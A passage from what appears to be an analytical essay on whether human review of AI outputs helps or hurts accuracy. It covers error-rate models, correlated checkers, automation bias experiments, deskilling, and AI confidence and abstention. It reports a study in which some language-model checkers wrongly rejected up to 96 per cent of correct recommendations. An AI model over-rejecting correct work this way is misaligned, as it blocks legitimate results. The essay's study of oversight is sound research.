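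Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on what it costs. In the same paper's model, an output has probability q of being right, an error costs L, a review costs c, and an output is still wrong with probability r after review. Reviewing it is worthwhile only if q is less than 1 − r − c/L. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review and r is 2 per cent, a person should review any output with less than a 97 per cent chance of being right. If an error costs only ten times as much, the threshold drops to 88 per cent, so no single threshold suits every case. The model is simple. In particular, it treats r as a constant, but if a reviewer makes some right outputs wrong, r depends on how many were right to begin with.

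### When both checkers miss the same cases

A second check is most useful when the two checkers make different mistakes, as the Andersons hoped the pathologist and the cancer program would. Suppose each check misses 20 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, of errors will get past both checks. If the checks miss exactly the same errors, 20 per cent will get past both, and the second check adds nothing. If the correlation between the misses is 0.5, 12 per cent will get past both.

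In all three situations, the second check catches 80 per cent of errors when tested on the machine's raw output. When tested on the errors that the first check missed, it catches 80 per cent, none, or 40 per cent, depending on the situation. The formula for a second check should use only the rate for missed errors. The person in the table above, who catches 30 per cent of the errors the automated check misses, might catch a far larger share if they checked the raw output instead.

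Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if neither checker influences the other. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and two programs trained on similar data can miss the same kinds of cases. How often different AI models fail on the same cases has to be measured. Misses can also overlap less than they would by chance. In the extreme, two checks that each miss 20 per cent of cases, but never the same ones, would together miss nothing. A hospital choosing a second check might reasonably prefer a weaker one that works from different evidence to a stronger one that works from the same image.

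Agreement between checkers is equally hard to interpret without knowing how independent they are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI's flag merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5 per cent, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will be badly overconfident.

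Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, model it more fully in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, the person and the AI each have some cues about the right answer, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who correctly allows for the overlap is always at least as accurate with the AI as the person or the AI would be alone. Someone who treats the AI's answer as entirely new evidence counts the shared cues twice, and once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with that person.

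How accurate an AI must be to do better alone than with a person making the final decision depends on how many cues the two share. If a person is right 84 per cent of the time alone, gives the AI's opinion full weight and shares half of its cues, the model's equations put that threshold at about 90 per cent accuracy for the AI. If the person shares nine-tenths of the AI's cues, the threshold is about 85 per cent. A weak AI that shares most of its cues with such a person can even make them less accurate than they were without it.

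When the group fitted the model to quiz answers from people paired with older chatbots, the answers did not fit the assumption that people ignore the overlap completely. The larger problem was that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The theory still implies that if a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person has used the available information badly. Better training or a better procedure could in principle remove the loss, though it is unclear whether anyone can do that in a busy clinic.

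### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Many systems give a confidence score or raise a flag, and people review only the doubtful cases. If the machine from the earlier example, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time, flags 80 per cent of its wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its right ones, the reviewer sees 80 wrong outputs and 495 right ones in 10,000 cases. The error rate among these 575 cases is 14 per cent, well above the reviewer's break-even point of 3.8 per cent. With the same catch rate of 50 per cent and spoil rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and spoils about 10 right outputs. That leaves about 70 errors, compared with 248 when the reviewer checks every case.

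The same reviewer therefore raises the error rate when checking every case but lowers it when checking only one in 17. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the general condition for language models that revise only their doubtful answers, and the condition also applies to human review. The flag must be at least (1 − e)f/(ed) times as likely to appear on a wrong output as on a right one. This threshold is the harm ratio above, about four in this example. The flag here is 16 times as likely, well above the threshold.

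This result assumes that the reviewer's rates are the same for flagged cases as for ordinary ones, which is doubtful. Flagged cases tend to be difficult, and a reviewer who knows that a case was flagged may be quicker to change the answer. If the spoil rate on flagged cases were 10 per cent instead of 2, the reviewer would spoil about 50 right outputs while correcting 40, so the review would add more errors than it removed.

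Flags also limit what review can achieve, because even a skilled reviewer cannot correct the 20 of the 100 errors that carried no flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In the baseline, the AI flagged 80 per cent of the errors it could detect, and human reviewers corrected 80 per cent of the flagged errors. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases brought just 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25 jurisdictions to the target, even when the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors. Only ordinary review could find the kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

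### Catching more or spoiling less

In practice, a reviewer's catch rate and spoil rate trade off, much as misses and false alarms do, although the examples so far treat them as separate. A radiologist who changes a report at the first doubt catches more errors but also spoils more correct reports.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, or response bias, is how much evidence of an error the reviewer requires before acting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory for studying human oversight because a reviewer can miss errors through low sensitivity or a strict criterion, and the remedies differ. They extend it from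 inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which outputs are errors.

The best criterion for changing an output depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general rule. When all mistakes are equally serious, a reviewer should change an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where e is the machine's error rate. That factor is 9 for a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and 99 for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

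This helps explain what went wrong in the first worked example. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who catches 50 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of correct answers acts once the factor reaches about 8. That threshold is nearly ideal for the machine with a 10 per cent error rate but much too low for the machine with a 1 per cent error rate. If the reviewer kept the same sensitivity but raised the threshold to 99, the catch rate would drop to about 11 per cent and the spoil rate to about one in 1,800. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 11 of the machine's 100 errors and introduce 5 new ones, leaving about 94.

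An ideal reviewer never raises the error rate, since leaving every output alone is always an option. But reviewing 10,000 cases prevents only six errors, which is a small benefit for that much work. Even if reviewers behave perfectly, the cost of review is still an argument against having humans check a very accurate machine.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between the fixed rates and the ideal. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reviews work on memory which suggests that people often adjust their criterion too little when conditions change. They do adjust it, though, and can overlook more as a result. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known visual search experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Targets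 are even rarer in much real work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for cancer screening and airport baggage well below 1 per cent. A catch rate measured when errors are common will probably be too high for a machine that seldom errs. The spoil rate may be too high as well, so it isn't obvious whether the final sum will be too high or too low.

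The theory also applies to pairs of checkers. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and a human operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors, as on a flight deck or in a control room. Designers usually choose the setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different setting works better for the alarm and operator together, because the operator's response to alarms depends on how many there are and how much other work the operator has. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the ideal operator uses one criterion when the alarm sounds and another when it is silent.

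An automated checker can have a badly placed criterion too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking. The models caught almost every planted error regardless of the detail given. But the worst model rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account of its checking and 96 per cent when it gave a long one. If each of those rejections counts as a spoiled output, that model's break-even point is an error rate of 37 per cent in the first case and 49 per cent in the second. Judged by its catch rate alone, it would have looked like an excellent checker. The increase in wrong rejections was concentrated in three open-weight models, while the other two, which were stronger,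 hardly changed.

### Showing that errors are rare

The argument for removing a check often relies on the machine's error rate being very low, and showing this takes more evidence than it may seem. A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all right is (1 − p) to the power n. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate compatible with an error-free test is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, that rate is very close to 3/n.

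Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* gives a typical example: if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble after taking a painkiller, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. For document-reading software, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or roughly 47,000 cases if the test finds a single error.

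An advocate of using AI alone needs more of this evidence for some claims than for others. Fewer than 80 error-free cases would show that a machine's error rate is below 3.8 per cent, the break-even point for the first illustrative reviewer. The larger numbers are needed when each error is grave, or when reviewers introduce so few errors that their break-even point is very low.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent of one another. If the most likely failure is one that affects every image from a particular scanner, then for that failure 30,000 scans from 100 scanners are closer to 100 separate trials, and the bound is 3 per cent. The rule further assumes that the cases resemble those the machine will handle in use and that the machine stays the same, so a software update weakens the evidence. The bound applies to the average error rate across all cases. *Exploring the scientific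 underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 scans are of children, the test shows only that the error rate for children is below one in 100.

Finally, somebody must be able to recognise an error when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the reference standard reveals only half of the machine's errors, 30,000 cases with no detected errors show that the error rate is below two in 10,000, not below one in 10,000.

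Those who want to keep the human check have a similar problem with the catch rate, which gets harder to estimate as the machine improves. The spoil rate is fairly easy to estimate because correct outputs are plentiful. But a machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes only 100 errors in 10,000 cases, enough to estimate a catch rate of 50 per cent to within about ten points. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent there are only ten errors, and the estimate is close to useless.

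*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends periodically planting known faults in the work under review and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends comparing how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong, since a reviewer who never overrides a fallible machine is not really reviewing it. Planted faults provide enough errors to measure the reviewer's catch rate, but they also make errors more common. If people search better when there is more to find, the measured rate will be somewhat too high unless the planted faults are rare or a permanent part of the job.

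## How well people catch a machine's errors

To find out whether human review introduces more errors than it corrects, researchers need three sets of answers to the same cases: the machine's, people's own, and those people give after seeing the machine's. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports all three for 15 cases that participants classified as cancer or benign. On their own, participants were right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 cases, or 80 per cent. With its advice, participants were right 67 per cent of the time, which was better than they did alone but worse than if they had copied the AI's answers.

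Participants who saw the AI's advice were right 27 per cent of the time on the three cases it got wrong (their catch rate) and wrong 23 per cent of the time on the 12 it got right (their spoil rate). In 100 cases of the same mix, they would correct five or six of the AI's 20 errors and spoil about 19 of its 80 right answers. For these people and this AI, the premise that a human check spoils at least as much as it catches is true by a wide margin. That isn't very surprising, since people who can barely do a task are unlikely to be good at checking someone else's work on it.

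### Comparing hybrids with the better party

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) took 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a Hedges' g of -0.23. (Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.) The combinations did considerably better than people alone, with a g of 0.64.

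The average loss means that anyone who knew beforehand which party was stronger should usually have used that party alone, though sometimes that was the person rather than the AI. The comparison slightly understates how well hybrids did, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The experiments most relevant to removing the human check are those in which the AI was stronger, and there the hybrid fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Where people were stronger, the hybrid beat both parties and outperformed people alone by 0.46.

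Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time. In every 100 reviews, therefore, people wrongly changed four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at classifying birds, but people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90, so people corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they wrongly changed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

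These results support the premise only for reviewers who are weaker than the machine and for a particular kind of review. In more than 95 per cent of the hybrids, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A radiologist given a finished report that stands unless changed may overturn fewer correct answers. Many of the participants were students or online workers, and results varied greatly between experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Confirmation bias* that the average loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. But models have improved a great deal since then, so more tasks now fall in the group where the AI is stronger than the person, which had the largest losses.

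Clinical research has found similar results. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for the teams, but they defined effectiveness in different ways, and a team can outperform unaided doctors while still doing worse than the AI alone.

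People still have something to contribute. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' than the models' errors differed from one another. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combining physicians' and models' answers gave the most accurate diagnoses. More generally, a statistical rule that merges independent human and AI judgements often does better than either source alone. The loss in accuracy seems to come from how people use the machine's answer once they see it.

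### When the advice is wrong

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 mammograms, 12 had wrong suggestions.

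| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The best-known result is the drop in accuracy when the advice was wrong, a clear case of commission errors, which experience reduced but did not prevent. But readers also chose the wrong category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was correct. The last column combines the two rates, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong suggestions in the test. A reader who had copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, better than the less experienced groups and about the same as the most experienced one. If their accuracy rates with correct and wrong advice stayed the same, even the most experienced readers would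 lower the overall accuracy of a system that was wrong less than about 28 per cent of the time.

That last figure is not a reliable estimate for a real clinic. A reader can differ from the reference by one BI-RADS category without changing the patient's care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the readings had no consequences and that wrong suggestions were far more common than in systems doctors use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

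A smaller experiment used a commercial product and compared the same readers with and without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with the AI's prompts. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those 14 cancers was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. Missing a cancer that the AI failed to flag is an omission error. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when the readers used the AI.

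False alarms had no such effect. In healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged, readers were right 39 per cent of the time with its prompts and 21 per cent without them. The team therefore advises manufacturers to put more effort into avoiding misses, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. However, a setting that produces more prompts also slows reading. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

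Inexperienced readers of medical images may be less able to dismiss false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable when they worked without AI, but only 23 per cent when they saw the false flags. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The feedback still helped overall, even though the model was poor.

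People can also notice an error and fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees gave each breast image a BI-RADS category and then decided how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, 19.4 per cent of management decisions still followed the AI. Anyone who measured only how well these trainees read images would overestimate how many of the AI's errors they corrected.

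### Rare errors and long watches

In these experiments the AI was wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, because researchers need plenty of errors to measure a catch rate. A good system might be wrong in 1 per cent of cases or fewer. That difference matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

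A reviewer's targets are the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. If the miss rates from the visual search experiment described earlier carried over, a reviewer would catch 93% of the errors when half the outputs were wrong, but only 70% when 100 in 10,000 were wrong. Improving the machine would therefore lower the share of errors that the reviewer catches, though the spoil rate may fall too.

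Vigilance also declines during a watch, after about half an hour by Bainbridge's account. The low-prevalence effect, by contrast, can affect even a well-rested searcher. The two often occur together in jobs that consist of waiting for a reliable system to fail.

People may also miss more of a machine's errors over time because they come to trust it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether they showed more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. Students who had been told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of those ten, and made more of these errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. Their error rate fell again after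 the AI was removed, so fatigue alone probably does not explain the increase.

The students caught about 71 per cent of the errors, a far higher share than the radiologists caught in the mammography experiment. Judging which colour is more common is much easier than choosing the right category for a mammogram. Reviewers catch more errors when they can easily verify the answer, so a catch rate from an easy task is a poor guide to the rate on a hard one.

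### Rejecting good advice

The readers who overruled correct BI-RADS suggestions made the opposite mistake to automation bias. Mistakes of this kind, which include algorithm aversion, can cancel out the benefit of a good system. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatician at Harvard, about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78 per cent of them by a standard measure of accuracy, yet on average its help did not make them more accurate. Rajpurkar's team found that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, which the team calls automation neglect. The AI helped most when its predictions were confident and the radiologist was not, and it did harm when its predictions were uncertain.

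Sánchez describes a trial with written cases that found an even wider gap. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex cases to diagnose. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4, and half had only conventional resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which.

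The same person can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. The radiologists in the mammography experiment followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones, because they could not tell which was which. The problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

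Chess has the longest record of people working with a stronger machine. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to the computer Deep Blue the year before, helped start "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their method and their skill at steering the computers and comparing their analyses, but this advantage had disappeared by 2017.

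Unlike medical reviewers, the people on the chess teams chose to work with computers, practised over many games, and found out after each one whether they had won. They still eventually stopped helping, which suggests that training and feedback can't preserve the value of a human check forever if the machine keeps improving and the person has no information that it lacks. A doctor often does have such information, perhaps from talking to the patient, whereas a chess player and a computer work from the same board.

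### Deskilling

A human check also depends on skills that people may lose once the machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to draw boxes around suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

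Sánchez recounts a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded.

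The study was observational, with no control group, so the software may not have caused the decline. Rosenbluth notes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, and may have paid less attention to each one. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, the detection rate in examinations that used the software was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before it arrived. Randomised trials elsewhere, however, have found that such software raises detection. A change in patients or workload would be a simpler explanation for both declines, though perhaps the doctors lost more skill in a few months than the software could make up for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against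 concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

People who use AI can also learn to make its mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students classified the last 25 samples without the AI. Those who had been told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 19 per cent of the type it had always got wrong, but only 3 per cent of the mirror-image type, which was equally difficult. A reviewer who has learned the machine's errors will tend to miss the same cases as the machine.

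Some people may never learn to catch a machine's errors. Centrum.cz describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. In some conditions, those who had AI help scored 17 per cent lower afterwards. Most of the worst results came from people who left the work to the AI or kept adjusting its output without first understanding the problem.

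Deskilling can support either side of the argument. It will probably weaken a human check over time, which is a reason not to rely on one. But removing the check would take away even more practice, leaving people less able to step in if the system failed. Robert Wachter, in Rosenbluth's article, asks whether the loss matters, since new tools have always made some old skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who co-wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI is different because its performance changes as the world does, so somebody has to keep supervising it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes regular work without the system, just as pilots must practise flying without the autopilot. In medicine, some patients would have to go without the AI's help so that doctors stay able to supervise it.

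### Warnings, training and feedback

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the machine makes errors. Vicente and Matute told some students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and told others, equivalently, that 80 per cent were correct. The first group misclassified 13 per cent of the samples where the AI was wrong and the second 20 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for students who were told nothing about its accuracy. Only the difference between 13 and 29 was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Students who received the warning did no worse on the samples where the AI was right. A general warning also helped in a follow-up experiment. In a third experiment, however, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

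There is less evidence so far that training helps people catch errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half of them received suggestions from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Despite the course, they reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose suggestions had no planted errors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

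Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when an explanation was trustworthy. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

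When people had explanations but no feedback, the hybrid fell short of the better party by 0.31. When they had both, it was 0.30 ahead, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so another difference between the studies might explain the result. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with results for every case and found that, when the available signals were informative, participants learned to side with a better AI. This would lower their spoil rate, but it might also lower their catch rate. A reviewer who learns to defer completely has the same accuracy as the AI.

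Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate, but radiologists may wait years to learn that they missed a cancer. Planting known errors in their work would give them faster feedback. Software researchers have proposed the same method for measuring catch rates.

Telling people to investigate for themselves can backfire. Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4 after telling them that it was usually but not always right. In one study, participants could check the answers online, and they became more confident in the model's answers even when those were wrong. In another, with 192 participants, some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments in which people who talked to a model had outperformed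 both the model and people alone. Much of the gain probably came from people who already had knowledge that the model lacked, and the researchers expect such gains to shrink as models improve.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Radiologists who record their own impression before seeing the AI's answer can't be influenced by it at that stage. This precaution is sensible, but it has not clearly beaten the alternatives in tests. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT that compared the clinician's diagnosis with its own and commented on where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who gave their opinion first averaged 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85, compared with 75 for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90. The differences between the two AI-assisted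 groups, and between each of them and the AI alone, were not statistically significant.

The order of answering did affect the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second and 3 per cent of the time when it answered first. The design called for independent opinions, but a model that has seen the clinician's list may just be agreeing with it. A clinician who takes that agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. The person and the system should therefore each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

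Other comparisons favour working side by side. In the review by Liu and colleagues, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar gains in accuracy from working in sequence and working together. But in most cases, physicians who worked in sequence were either right along with the AI or wrong along with it, and both were wrong in about 40 per cent of cases. Physicians who used the AI throughout agreed with it less and were no less accurate. These results don't refute the proposal, because a hand-off differs from a firm first judgement, but they suggest that the order of work matters less than whether the person keeps reasoning about the case.

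### Separate roles

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose dividing the work between doctor and machine instead of having both make the same judgement. In the usual arrangement, Rajpurkar says, radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises the pair's 2025 editorial, which offers three alternatives. The AI can go first, for example by assembling the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then does the interpretation. The radiologist can go first, and the AI then writes the report and recommends follow-up. Or the hospital can allocate whole cases, with some going to AI alone, some to a radiologist, and the rest to both.

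Allocating cases removes the human check on some of them. If the AI clears normal scans by itself, the radiologist can't wrongly overrule it, but also can't catch a cancer it missed. In Rajpurkar's version, the AI reads the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This depends on the AI being confident in the right cases, because no clinician would check a wrong answer given with high confidence. In the 15 cancer cases at the start of this section, the AI made one of its three errors with 94 per cent confidence.

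Rajpurkar and Topol present their scheme as a framework that hospitals still need to pilot. Hardly anyone has tested the general idea of assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did so. In those three, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 on average, with a confidence interval from -0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate loss.

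## How well machines catch their own errors

Rajpurkar's scheme for dividing up cases works only if the AI reports low confidence in the ones it gets wrong. The argument for using AI alone depends on the same ability on a larger scale, because its third premise is that self-monitoring catches enough of the remaining errors.

Self-monitors differ mainly in how much they share with what they check. A confidence score comes from the same calculation as the answer. A second model does its own calculation but may have learned from much of the same text. A program that checks mathematical proofs works quite differently from the model that wrote the proof. The more the two share, the more likely it is that whatever caused an error will also keep the monitor from catching it.

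### Confidence and abstention

A classifier that reads scans assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. A language model assigns one to each possible next word, and it can also give its confidence as a percentage when asked. Designers can set a threshold and have the system abstain when its confidence is lower.

A confidence score can be accurate and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every case. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers, because they all have the same score. A system that abstains when its confidence is low also needs discrimination, meaning that its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones.

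Both properties can fail on unfamiliar cases. A classifier that can only choose between "bleed" and "no bleed" has to divide its confidence between the two even if the input is a scan of a knee. Designers can add a separate detector for unusual inputs, but it will also miss some of them and flag some ordinary ones.

In *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Grote argues that to be trustworthy, a medical AI system must convey how uncertain it is about each case. Grote is responding to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that doctors can justifiably rely on an opaque system if the process behind it is reliable. Reliability is an average over many patients, while a doctor has to decide whether to believe the system about one. Grote has in mind a doctor who weighs the output. If the AI works alone, the same signal helps only if uncertain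 cases can be referred, for example to a specialist or for a further test.

Current models vary widely in how well they recognise what they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm measures the share on which it guessed instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

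If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a model with a rate of 59 per cent would give 236 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4 per cent would give 16. That is a very large difference for anyone considering using AI alone. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. However, the rate doesn't account for correct answers a model misses by declining, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. To judge a cautious model, a buyer also needs to know how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

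### Comparing repeated answers

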